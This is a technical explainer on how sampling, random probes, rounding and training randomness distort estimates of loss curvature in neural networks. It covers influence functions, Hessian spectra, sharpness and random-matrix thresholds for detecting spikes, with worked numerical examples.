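# Estimation noise in influence functions, Hessian spectra and sharpness measures

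## What do influence functions, Hessian spectra and sharpness measure?

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, or weights, to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of training examples. Influence functions, Hessian spectra and sharpness measures all describe a trained network using the curvature of that loss, which is how fast its slope changes as the weights change. An influence function estimates how much a single training example contributed to a given output. A Hessian spectrum ranks directions in weight space from steeply curved to flat, and researchers look for meaningful directions among them. Sharpness summarizes the curvature around a trained network in one number, which people use to compare networks.

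Modern networks have millions or billions of weights, so hardly anyone computes their curvature exactly. Researchers estimate it from part of the data, with random test vectors, in limited-precision arithmetic, and usually for a single training run. Each of these shortcuts adds error, some of which is random and can look like structure.

### A loss with two parameters

Take a model with only two weights, whose loss is

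$$L(w_1,w_2)=\tfrac12\left(5w_1^2+8w_1w_2+5w_2^2\right).$$

The gradient is the list of slopes, one per weight: $(5w_1+4w_2,\;4w_1+5w_2)$. At the point $(1,0)$ it equals $(5,4)$, so the loss rises in both directions. At $(0,0)$ it is zero, and the loss has its minimum there. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

A matrix turns most vectors it multiplies. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor. Here $H$ takes $(1,1)$ to $(9,9)$ and leaves $(1,-1)$ unchanged, so the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* that a slice through the loss along an eigenvector is a parabola whose curvature is the eigenvalue. Moving one unit from the minimum raises the loss by 4.5 along the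 steep direction and by 0.5 along the flat one.

Real Hessians can also have negative eigenvalues, which cause trouble for any method that inverts the matrix. The usual remedy is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Suppose a model multiplies its two weights $u$ and $v$, and the loss is half the squared difference between $uv$ and a target of 1. At $u=2$, $v=1$ the output is 2 and the error is 1. The Hessian splits into two parts:

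$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\3&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first part comes from the curvature of the squared error. The second is the curvature of the model, which is nonzero because $uv$ is not linear in its weights, multiplied by the error of 1. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first part, so its eigenvalues are 5 and 0, while the Hessian's are roughly 5.85 and −0.85. With a target of 2, the error would be zero and the two matrices would be equal. More generally, *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) explains that the second part is negligible when the network fits nearly every training example, and also in very wide networks whose output stays close to linear in the weights.

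### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions are older than deep learning. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces them to robust statistics, where people wanted to know which outlier was pulling a regression line away from the rest of the data. They could delete each example in turn and refit, but that takes $N$ refits for $N$ examples. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought to neural networks the faster method of using derivatives to estimate the effect of each deletion without refitting.

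Let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $N$ training examples, with its minimum at the weights $\theta^\star$. Give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, and let $\theta(\varepsilon)$ be the new minimum. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\varepsilon))=0.$$

Differentiate this with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon=0$. The first term yields the Hessian times the movement of the weights, the other yields the example's gradient, and solving for the movement gives

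$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

Now pick a quantity $m$ to explain, such as the loss on a query (a test input of interest). By the chain rule it changes at the rate $-\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)$. Deleting the example amounts to $\varepsilon=-1/N$, so the predicted change from deletion is

$$\Delta m\approx\frac1N\,\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^\star):$$

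query gradient, times inverse Hessian, times training gradient. If $m$ is a loss and the result is positive, deletion would make the query worse, so the example was helping.

The inverse Hessian can give two examples very different influences even when their gradients have the same length and the same inner product with the query gradient. In the first two-weight model, with 100 training examples and a query gradient of $(1,0)$, this is true of example A, with gradient $(1,1)$, and example B, with gradient $(1,-1)$. A's gradient lies along the steep direction, where the other data constrain the weights strongly, so the inverse Hessian divides its effect by 9. B's lies along the flat direction, where the divisor is 1. The predicted changes are about 0.0011 for A and 0.01 for B.

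In practice, researchers add a positive constant, called damping, to every eigenvalue before inverting the matrix. With damping of 1, the divisors become 10 and 2, and B's lead over A shrinks from a factor of nine to a factor of five. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that combining damping with the Gauss-Newton matrix has become common because it guarantees an invertible matrix even when training stopped short of a minimum.

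The derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, where the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) obtains the invertible Hessian by assuming strong convexity, which roughly means that the loss is a single bowl with no flat directions. Neural networks do not satisfy this condition. Koh and Liang first tested the formula on logistic regression for handwritten digits, where the predicted changes closely matched those from actual deletion and retraining. They then tested it on a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights that had not converged, using damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between predictions and retraining was 0.86. However, they restarted the retraining from the existing weights, so this check leaves out the variation that a fresh random start would bring.

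Influence functions are used to support claims that a model's output came from particular training data. In one of Koh and Liang's demonstrations, a model that predicted hospital readmission misjudged children because its training set included only four, three of whom had been readmitted. The problem wasn't apparent from the model's coefficients, but the influence scores showed that the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Koh and Liang also used influence functions to find mislabelled emails in a spam dataset, and later groups have applied the method to language models with around 50 billion parameters.

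### Spectra, sharpness and basins

The spectrum is the full list of Hessian eigenvalues. In trained classifiers it usually consists of a dense bulk of small eigenvalues and a few large outliers. Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, observed outliers in all their experiments and cite work by Vardan Papyan that connects the outliers to differences between the average gradients of the classes.

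*Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) cites earlier findings that the gradient lies mostly within the span of the Hessian's top eigenvectors, that this span stays fairly stable during training, and that the eigenvectors indicate which parameters a model is sensitive to. It also cites a suggestion that the useful updates happen in flatter directions, which is in some tension with the idea that the top of the spectrum matters most in training.

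Interpretability researchers also assign functions to the directions. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted the weight directions of an open language model, OLMo-2 7B, by curvature, using a layer-by-layer approximation called K-FAC with statistics from about 20 million tokens of text. In one layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the steepest tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. Removing flat directions suppressed verbatim recitation but also damaged arithmetic and fact retrieval. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) instead uses the Hessian of a behavioural loss with respect to a steering vector, which is added to the model's internal activations to change its behaviour, and separates a sharp subspace from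 a flat one.

Sharpness measures how steeply the loss rises around a solution. One definition is the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which is 9 in the first example. Another is the largest rise in loss within a given radius, which for the same loss and a radius of 0.1 is $\tfrac12\cdot9\cdot0.1^2=0.045$. The best-known claim about sharpness is that flatter solutions generalise better, meaning that they do better on new data. The evidence for this is patchy. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) finds a clear positive correlation between flatness and generalisation in restricted settings, such as one family of image networks with particular training choices, but the correlation does not hold when all the models are compared together.

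Researchers also use sharpness to tell basins apart. A basin is a region of weight space where low-loss paths connect the solutions. The simplest path is a straight line, and the standard test along it is the loss barrier. *BUMP* (2026) defines the barrier between two models of about equal loss as the highest loss on the line between them minus the average of their losses. If both models have a loss of 0.2 and the loss peaks at 1.1 along the line, the barrier is 0.9. A barrier near zero means the two models are in the same basin, at least in the linear sense.

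Whether two solutions count as connected depends on which paths are allowed. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) explains that curved low-loss paths can join solutions that a straight line does not, and that researchers now often reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before drawing the line. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) uses a stricter notion, a convex basin, in which the loss rises by no more than a small tolerance along straight lines down to shared minima. That paper relates basins to models' learned behaviour, for example whether a language model judges that one sentence implies another merely because they share words. Curvature at one point describes only the immediate surroundings. This is one motive for alternatives such as the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of low-loss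 weights shrinks as the allowed loss falls.

### Three things an estimate can be an estimate of

Whether an estimate is noisy depends on what it is supposed to estimate, and the literature has three different targets in play.

One is the curvature of the actual training loss, averaged over the $N$ examples in the training set. Compute the Hessian on all $N$ and, apart from rounding, there is no error left. A batch of $B$ examples gives only an approximation. Granziol and colleagues show that each entry of the batch Hessian is right on average, with a variance of

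$$\left(\frac1B-\frac1N\right)\times(\text{variance of that entry across single examples}).$$

At $B=N$ this is zero.

Another target is the curvature of the loss over the whole data distribution from which the training set was sampled. This is the target that matters for claims about generalisation. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) treats the batch Hessian as a random matrix and the true Hessian as a fixed one. For this target the $1/N$ drops out of the formula, and the full training set becomes one large batch. In CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, a batch of 512 leaves each entry with a standard error of about 4.4% of the spread between single images, and the full set still leaves about 0.45%. Even errors this small can add up along some direction, because a network with 50 million weights has a Hessian with $2.5\times10^{15}$ entries.

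Nobody can observe the curvature over the whole data distribution directly. Granziol and colleagues approximated it by enlarging CIFAR-100 a hundredfold with flipped, shifted and cropped copies of its images, then recomputing the Hessian spectrum of a trained VGG-16 network. The extreme eigenvalues shrank slightly and the overall shape of the spectrum stayed the same. They concluded that the training-set spectrum may be close to the true one, which reverses the conclusion of an earlier paper by Granziol and others. The test is weaker than the factor of 100 suggests, because a flipped photograph of a dog adds much less information than a photograph of another dog. It also compares only eigenvalues, and two matrices with the same eigenvalues can have quite different eigenvectors.

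The remaining target is the average effect over repeated training runs. Networks start from random weights and see their data in random order, so the same dataset can produce different models. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that even the random seed can significantly change an example's influence. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat training as drawing a sample from a distribution of possible models, and ask how removing an example changes that distribution. They call the shift in the mean "mean influence", and point out that the usual metric for attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), already measures it. LDS is the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. However, the mean can miss other changes in the distribution. In a small regression problem,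 they found one training point whose removal hardly moved the average prediction but greatly widened the spread between runs.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues link the influence function, a formula computed from a single model, to an average over many models. They differentiate through every step of a training run to get the sensitivity of its final weights to one example. They prove that, with long training and shrinking step sizes, this sensitivity converges to the influence function plus a component in directions of zero curvature. The proof doesn't require convexity, but it does require the nonzero eigenvalues to stay away from zero, which is a demanding condition for networks with most of their eigenvalues near zero. In a regression task on the strength of concrete, the correlation between the sensitivities and the influence function reached about 90% late in training.

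### Where the error comes from

Besides data subsampling, noise comes from the methods used to avoid writing out the full Hessian. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector with about as much computation as a gradient takes. Methods such as Lanczos iteration start from a random vector and use a series of these products to estimate the extreme eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. Estimates of totals, such as the sum of the eigenvalues, use random vectors called probes in a similar way. In the first two-weight example, the eigenvalues sum to 10. A probe with random entries of $+1$ or $-1$ gives 18 if the signs agree and 2 if they differ, so the estimate is correct on average but every single probe is off by 8.

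Rounding error is most visible when Hessian-vector products come from finite differences, as in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. This method subtracts the gradients at two nearby points and divides by the distance between them. If the points are 0.02 apart and each gradient entry has a rounding error of up to 0.001, an entry of the result can be off by as much as 0.1. Moving the points further apart reduces this error, but the result then includes curvature from further away.

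| Source | What differs between repeats | Kind of error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subsampling | The examples in the estimate | Noise. Vanishes for the training loss once all $N$ examples are in; remains for the data distribution | More examples |
| Random probes and rounding | Probe and starting vectors; the last digits of each number | Mostly noise | More probes or iterations; higher precision |
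| Training randomness | Initial weights and data order | Noise for claims about repeated training; no error for claims about one finished model | More training runs |
| Systematic approximation | Nothing | Bias | A better approximation |

The error in the last row, which comes from replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix or K-FAC, does not shrink with more data. Some methods have both bias and noise. LiSSA, an iterative method for applying the inverse Hessian, truncates an infinite series, which causes a bias that shrinks with more iterations. It also draws new data at each step, which adds noise. Koh and Liang found that averaging ten runs of such a procedure gave accurate influence scores. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential examples.

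Even a measure computed without estimation error can be the wrong one for the question. If sharpness does not track generalisation across different kinds of model, for example, measuring it more precisely will not help predict how well those models generalise.

### Spurious and hidden directions

A spurious direction looks special in the estimate but has no matching feature in the quantity being estimated. Suppose the true Hessian is $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, so every direction has the same curvature. One batch gives a diagonal matrix with entries 1.5 and 0.5, and another gives one with entries 0.5 and 1.5. Their average equals the true Hessian, but each batch alone has a top direction with a curvature of 1.5, and that direction differs between the two. The largest eigenvalue is biased upward even though the matrix estimate is unbiased, because taking the maximum tends to select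 directions where the error is positive.

Tatzel and colleagues tested a trained image network after removing the other sources of randomness. They computed the top 100 eigenvectors of the Gauss-Newton matrix on a batch of 512 CIFAR-100 images, then measured the curvature along the same directions on the full training set. The curvature on the batch was roughly ten times as high. A direction can be real and still have an inflated eigenvalue, so this gap does not show that all 100 directions are spurious. But a direction's eigenvalue on the batch that produced it is poor evidence of whether the direction is real.

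A hidden direction stands out in the true quantity but not in the estimate. Suppose the true curvatures along two axes are 1.2 and 1.0, and a batch errs by −0.3 on the first and +0.3 on the second. The estimates are then 0.9 and 1.3, so the wrong axis appears to have the largest curvature. Researchers measure such errors by the overlap, which is the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated eigenvector and the true one. A perfect match has an overlap of 1, and here the overlap is 0 because the two axes are perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of a million weights have an expected overlap of one in a million, so even an overlap of 0.1 would be a strong sign that the match isn't due to chance.

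Whether a direction is real or spurious depends on the target. A direction that a few odd training images create is real in the training loss but may be spurious for the data distribution. Noise also affects some parts of the spectrum more than others. *A Random Matrix Theory Approach to Damping in Deep Learning* (2020) starts from the principle that a batch estimates the sharp directions of the true loss more reliably than the flat ones. Noise is therefore less of a problem for sharpness and the outliers of a spectrum than for influence functions, which divide by the eigenvalues and so give the flat directions the most weight. For each tool, the question is how many of its directions are spurious, how many real ones stay hidden, and how much of either is due to noise.

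## When does noise create or hide a direction?

An estimated Hessian is the true Hessian plus an error matrix $E$. The usual measure of the error's size is the spectral norm $\|E\|$, the largest factor by which $E$ stretches any vector. When $\|E\|$ is small, the error changes the eigenvalues only slightly, but it can rotate the eigenvectors by a large angle.

### Eigenvalues are stable, eigenvectors less so

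Sort the true eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and the estimated ones $\hat\lambda_i$ from largest to smallest. Weyl's inequality guarantees that no eigenvalue moves by more than the size of the error:

$$|\hat\lambda_i-\lambda_i|\le\|E\|.$$

For eigenvectors, the corresponding result is the Davis-Kahan theorem. It limits the angle between an estimated eigenvector and the true one, but the limit depends on how close the other eigenvalues are:

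$$\sin\angle(\hat v_i,v_i)\le\frac{\|E\|}{\delta_i},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the distance from $\lambda_i$ to the nearest of the other estimated eigenvalues. Mixing true and estimated eigenvalues is awkward in practice. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version that uses only the gap between true eigenvalues, at the price of doubling the bound.

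Take a true Hessian with curvatures 1.00 and 0.98, and add an off-diagonal error of 0.01:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.00&0\\0&0.98\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0.01\\0.01&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.00&0.01\\0.01&0.98\end{pmatrix}.$$

The error has norm 0.01. The new eigenvalues are $0.99\pm\sqrt{0.01^2+0.01^2}$, or about 1.004 and 0.976, so each has moved by about 0.004. The eigenvectors have turned by an angle $\varphi$ with $\tan2\varphi=2\times0.01/(1.00-0.98)=1$, so $\varphi$ is 22.5 degrees and the overlap is 0.85. The Davis-Kahan limit here is 24.5 degrees, only slightly larger than the actual angle. If the curvatures had been 1.00 and 0.80, the same error would have turned the eigenvectors by less than 3 degrees.

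An error just over half the gap between two eigenvalues can make the estimated top eigenvector perpendicular to the true one. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the true eigenvalues are 3 on the first axis and 1 on the second, while the estimates are slightly below 2 and exactly 2. The estimated top eigenvector therefore lies along the second axis instead of the first.

When several eigenvalues are close together, the subspace spanned by their eigenvectors can be stable even if the individual vectors are not. If we add a third direction with curvature 0.10 to the example, the first two eigenvectors still mix easily, because their eigenvalues differ by only 0.02. But their common plane tilts only if they mix with the third direction, whose eigenvalue is 0.88 away. For a group of $d$ eigenvectors, the bound of Yu and colleagues grows by a factor of $\sqrt d$, so any error of norm 0.01 tilts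 the plane by at most $\arcsin(2\sqrt2\times0.01/0.88)$, which is less than 2 degrees.

If the two leading eigenvalues of the true matrix were equal, their eigenvectors would span a well-defined plane, but any direction in that plane could serve as the first eigenvector. Comparing eigenvectors one by one can therefore make a good estimate look bad. For a cluster of outlier eigenvalues, it is fairer to compare the subspaces that their eigenvectors span.

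The Davis-Kahan theorem requires a large gap because it covers the worst possible error matrix. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, calculate that guaranteeing a sine of at most 0.01 takes a gap of about 157 times the error. Random errors usually have a smaller effect than the worst case. If an $n\times n$ error matrix has independent entries with variance 1, its norm is about $2\sqrt n$, but the error $u^\top Ev$ between two directions chosen in advance is at most of order $\log n$. With $n=10{,}000$, the norm is about 200, while the error between two given directions is typically around 1. The norm is large because it measures the error along the directions that happen to fit the noise best, which are rarely the directions of interest.

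Tran and Vu use this difference to prove a sharper bound, which holds when the gap is at least four times the error. Apart from constants, logarithms and a factor for the number of large eigenvalues, it is

$$\frac{\|E\|}{\lambda}+\frac{x}{\delta},$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue in the leading group, $\delta$ is the gap below it, and $x$ is the largest error between any two of the large eigenvectors. For random noise $x$ is small, so a modest gap is enough. But the first term compares the noise with the eigenvalue itself, and a wide gap does not reduce it. If the noise is stronger than the eigenvalue, the estimated eigenvector can be completely random.

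### One spike in random noise

A simple model gives the exact point at which this happens. Suppose the true Hessian is flat in every direction except one, $v$, which has curvature $\theta$. Such an isolated eigenvalue is called a spike. The measured matrix is

$$\hat H=\theta\,vv^\top+X,$$

where $X$ is symmetric noise whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/n$. For large $n$, the eigenvalues of the noise alone fill the range from $-2\sigma$ to $2\sigma$ in the shape of a semicircle. This range is the bulk, and $2\sigma$ is its upper edge.

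The spike does not become visible gradually from zero. It has to pass a threshold, which bears the names of Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché and often goes by their initials, BBP. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, give a short argument for why it exists. If $w$ is an eigenvector of $\hat H$ with eigenvalue $z$, then

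$$(zI-X)\,w=\theta\,(v^\top w)\,v.$$

Multiplying both sides by $v^\top(zI-X)^{-1}$ and cancelling $v^\top w$ leaves

$$\frac1\theta=v^\top(zI-X)^{-1}v=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{z-x_k},$$

where the $x_k$ are the eigenvalues of the noise and $v_k$ is the component of $v$ along the $k$-th noise eigenvector. The spike has no special relation to the noise, so each $v_k^2$ is close to $1/n$. The sum is then close to the plain average of $1/(z-x_k)$, which I will not need beyond its usual symbol, $g(z)$. For the semicircle, $z=1/g+\sigma^2g$. Setting $g=1/\theta$ gives an eigenvalue at $z=\theta+\sigma^2/\theta$.

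Above the bulk, $g(z)$ is largest at the edge, where it equals $1/\sigma$. If $\theta$ is smaller than $\sigma$, then $1/\theta$ exceeds this maximum, so no eigenvalue leaves the bulk.

For $\theta>\sigma$, the results for large $n$ are:

$$\text{measured eigenvalue}=\theta+\frac{\sigma^2}{\theta},\qquad\text{overlap}=1-\frac{\sigma^2}{\theta^2},$$

$$\text{true curvature along the measured vector}=\theta\times\text{overlap}=\theta-\frac{\sigma^2}{\theta}.$$

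For $\theta$ below $\sigma$, the top eigenvalue stays at $2\sigma$ and the overlap tends to zero. The table shows three spikes with $\sigma=1$, so the edge of the bulk is at 2.

| True spike $\theta$ | Measured top eigenvalue | Overlap | True curvature along the measured vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 2.67 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

The spike at 3 is clearly visible, although its estimated eigenvector is 19 degrees off. The spike at 1.2 produces an eigenvalue barely outside the bulk, and its estimated eigenvector is 56 degrees off. The measured curvature along that vector is 5.5 times the true curvature, because noise pushes the eigenvalue above $\theta$ and tilts the vector towards directions that are truly flat. The spike at 0.9 is not visible at the top of the spectrum.

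In this model, the ratio of measured to true curvature depends only on $\theta/\sigma$. Tatzel and colleagues found a ratio of roughly ten for the top directions of a batch. That would correspond to a spike of about $1.1\sigma$ and an overlap of 0.18, though real networks may not fit the model.

Anyone who knows $\sigma$ can correct for the inflation. If the measured eigenvalue is $\hat\lambda$, the true curvature along the corresponding measured eigenvector is $\sqrt{\hat\lambda^2-4\sigma^2}$. For a measured eigenvalue of 2.033, this is 0.37. Near the edge, the correction is sensitive to small errors, and measuring the eigenvalue 0.01 too high would change the result to 0.42.

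With a few spikes instead of one, the formulas apply to each spike separately. Spikes at 3.0 and 2.9 would have overlaps of 0.89 and 0.88. The Davis-Kahan theorem gives no guarantee here, because the noise has norm 2 and the gap is only 0.1. But random noise tilts the spikes' eigenvectors towards the bulk much more than towards each other. These eigenvectors start to mix substantially only when the spikes are about $\sigma/\sqrt n$ apart, or 0.001 for a million weights. The 22.5-degree turn in the earlier example required an error that fell exactly between two close eigenvectors.

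### Pure noise also has a top eigenvector

Suppose $\theta=0$, so that the true Hessian has no curvature in any direction. The measured matrix still has a top eigenvector, because every symmetric matrix has one. Its direction is random, and its eigenvalue is close to $2\sigma$. This is the simplest case of a spurious direction. Software will return it with a positive curvature, and nothing in the output will mark it as noise. The noise also produces negative eigenvalues, down to $-2\sigma$, so a negative eigenvalue in a batch Hessian is weak evidence that the true loss curves downwards in some direction.

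A second, independent sample helps distinguish a spike from pure noise. Its curvature along the first sample's top eigenvector is an unbiased estimate of the true curvature in that direction. This estimate would be about 0.37 for the spike at 1.2 and about zero for pure noise.

Comparing the top eigenvectors of the two samples is also informative, but their overlap understates how closely each one matches the true direction. Each vector contains the spike direction plus its own noise, so if each has an overlap of $q$ with the spike direction, their overlap with each other is only about $q^2$. For the spike at 1.2 that is 0.09, which is far above chance in a large network even though it looks like a failure to replicate.

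### How much more data does a hidden spike need?

As long as the sample is a small part of the training set, $\sigma^2$ is inversely proportional to the sample size. The spike at 0.9 was hidden at $\sigma=1$ but emerges once $\sigma$ drops below 0.9, which takes $1/0.81$, or about 1.23, times as much data.

| Amount of data | Edge of the bulk | Top eigenvalue | Overlap with the spike |
|---|---|---|---|
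| 1× | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.23× | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 2× | 1.41 | 1.46 | 0.38 |
| 4× | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 12× | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A spike just below the threshold can therefore become visible with a little more data, but estimating its direction well takes far more. Weak spikes need a lot of data even to become visible, because the amount required grows as $1/\theta^2$. A spike of 0.1 would need more than 100 times the original sample to appear.

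The table also suggests that increasing the sample size can help distinguish noise from a real spike. The top eigenvalue of pure noise falls by 29% with each doubling of the sample, whereas a real spike settles at a fixed value. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* reports that the spectra of batch Hessians narrow as the batch grows, and that outliers appear over a range of batch sizes. It takes this as a sign that some of the true spikes are above the threshold.

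The threshold is perfectly sharp only for infinitely large matrices. In *Eigenvector distribution of random matrices under critical finite-rank deformations*, Bao, Wang and Zhu (2026) found that in a finite matrix, the overlap at the threshold is random and of order $n^{-1/3}$, and the transition spans a range of spike strengths whose relative width is of the same order. For a million weights, both are around 0.01. An overlap of 0.01 is of little practical use, but it is still ten thousand times the chance level.

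### Few examples make most directions look flat

Symmetric noise is a poor model for the Gauss-Newton matrix, which cannot have negative eigenvalues. For a model with one output and squared error, this matrix is the average of $gg^\top$ over the examples, where $g$ is the gradient of the output. It therefore has the form of a sample covariance matrix, which has a different formula for the threshold.

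Let there be $m$ examples and $n$ weights, and write $c=n/m$. Suppose the true matrix has eigenvalue 1 in every direction except for one spike with eigenvalue $\ell>1$. If the gradients are Gaussian, the bulk of the nonzero measured eigenvalues runs from $(1-\sqrt c)^2$ to $(1+\sqrt c)^2$, although every true eigenvalue in it is 1. The spike is visible when $\ell-1>\sqrt c$, and then

$$\text{measured eigenvalue}=\ell\left(1+\frac{c}{\ell-1}\right),\qquad\text{overlap}=\frac{1-c/(\ell-1)^2}{1+c/(\ell-1)}.$$

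With four examples per weight, $c=0.25$ and the bulk runs from 0.25 to 2.25. A spike of 3 appears at 3.375 with an overlap of 0.83. With one example for every four weights, $c=4$ and the upper edge of the bulk is at 9. The same spike is exactly at the threshold, and its overlap is zero.

The second case also shows the rank limit. Each $gg^\top$ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so the average of $m$ of them has at most $m$. When $n$ is larger than $m$, at least a fraction $1-1/c$ of the measured eigenvalues are exactly zero. Here that fraction is 75%, although the true curvature in those directions is 1, as in the rest of the bulk. The remaining 25% have an average measured eigenvalue of 4, which keeps the overall average at 1. Having too few examples thus makes a uniform spectrum look like a few steep directions in a flat landscape.

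Real networks are much further into this regime. In a classifier with 100 classes, each example adds at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues to the Gauss-Newton matrix. With 50 million weights and a batch of 512, the matrix has at most 51,200 nonzero eigenvalues, so about 99.9% of its directions look exactly flat whatever their true curvature. Using 50,000 training images would still leave at least 90% of the eigenvalues at zero. Zeros computed from all the training images are correct for the training loss, but they are not evidence that the loss is flat over the data distribution. This limit does not apply to the full Hessian, because the curvature of the network function can add many nonzero eigenvalues per example. False zeros are most harmful in influence functions.

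### Uneven noise and sudden transitions

The formulas for symmetric noise assume that the noise entries are independent and have equal variance, that the noise is unrelated to the spikes, that there are only a few spikes, and that the rest of the true Hessian is zero. *A Random Matrix Theory Approach to Damping in Deep Learning* obtains the semicircle for batch noise while allowing limited dependence between the entries and limited variation in their variances.

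Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022), in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, cite experiments in which network Hessians did not look like the standard random matrices. They therefore make a weaker assumption, that the eigenvectors of the noise are spread over all coordinates, roughly as random directions are. This allows the noise spectrum to have a different shape and the true Hessian to have a bulk of its own. Outliers still follow a formula, but it depends on the spectra of both the noise and the true Hessian.

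A true bulk makes spikes easier to hide. If the noise is still a semicircle and the true bulk has eigenvalues $\xi$, the overlap becomes

$$1-\sigma^2\times\text{average of }\frac{1}{(\theta-\xi)^2},$$

and the spike is hidden if this is not positive. Suppose half the true directions have curvature 0.5 and the other half are flat. With $\sigma=1$, the average for a spike at 1.2 is about 1.37, so the spike disappears, although it was visible against a completely flat background. What counts is how far the spike stands above the true bulk.

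Unequal noise variances also move the threshold. Ferreira and Metz (2026), in *BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model*, gave each row of the noise matrix its own random noise level. As they varied the distribution of these levels, the threshold sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and in some cases uneven noise made the spike easier to detect. They also cite work on sparse noise, where a few extremely large noise eigenvalues can fill the gap between the bulk and a real spike.

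Noise can also produce outliers. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi note that if the noise matrix has isolated eigenvalues, the measured matrix keeps them. For example, one odd image with a curvature of 1,000 along some direction adds nearly 2 to the curvature of a batch of 512. With $\sigma=0.5$, this would be well outside the bulk, yet the direction might be almost flat over the data distribution. An outlier is therefore strong evidence of a real direction only if the noise is fairly even.

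In the basic model, the overlap grows from zero as the spike passes the threshold. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) shows that it instead jumps to a positive value if the density of eigenvalues falls to zero faster than linearly at the edge of the bulk. This follows from the general formula for the overlap, $-1/(\theta^2g'(z))$. For a semicircle, the slope $g'$ is infinite at the edge, so the overlap is zero there. When the density falls faster than linearly, the slope stays finite and the overlap is positive.

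One case they consider is a sample covariance matrix in which the examples have unequal weights and few have weights near the maximum. In matrices of finite size, informative eigenvectors appeared well below the theoretical threshold, but the results varied widely between samples. In such cases, a single failure to find a direction is weak evidence, as is a single successful prediction of the threshold.

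Abrupt transitions also occur in simple neural networks. In *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025) studied two-layer networks that learn to imitate a teacher network of the same type. They examined how many examples it takes, at random initial weights, for an eigenvector at the lower end of the Hessian spectrum to point towards the teacher's weights. Extra hidden units reduced that number, with a few exceptions, and tended to make the transition abrupt. For a teacher with one hidden unit and a student with very many, the threshold approached half an example per input dimension. In *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026) found that adding noise to the data of linear networks hides the learned directions one after another, each at its own noise level.

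### Other ways to find a hidden spike

An overlap of zero means that the top eigenvector has failed as an estimator. Another method might still succeed, depending on what else is known about the spike and the noise. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (Perry, Wein and colleagues, 2018) studies this question for the basic model. If the noise is Gaussian and the spike is equally likely to point in any direction, no method can reliably detect it below the threshold. The same is true if every entry of the spike is known to be $+1/\sqrt n$ or $-1/\sqrt n$, even though this greatly narrows the search.

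A spike that can't be detected reliably can still leave weak evidence. A spike of 0.9 raises the sum of the eigenvalues by 0.9, while Gaussian noise with $\sigma=1$ gives that sum a standard deviation of about 1.4. A test based on the sum therefore does better than guessing, but it is unreliable and doesn't identify the spike's direction.

Other kinds of structure do lower the threshold. When the noise is not Gaussian, Perry and colleagues show that applying a suitable function to every matrix entry before computing the eigenvectors reveals weaker spikes. This is hard to use on large networks because Hessian-vector products do not provide the individual entries. An exhaustive search can also detect some spikes below the threshold if fewer than about 5% of their entries are nonzero, but it takes too much computation in high dimensions, and researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm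 can do the same.

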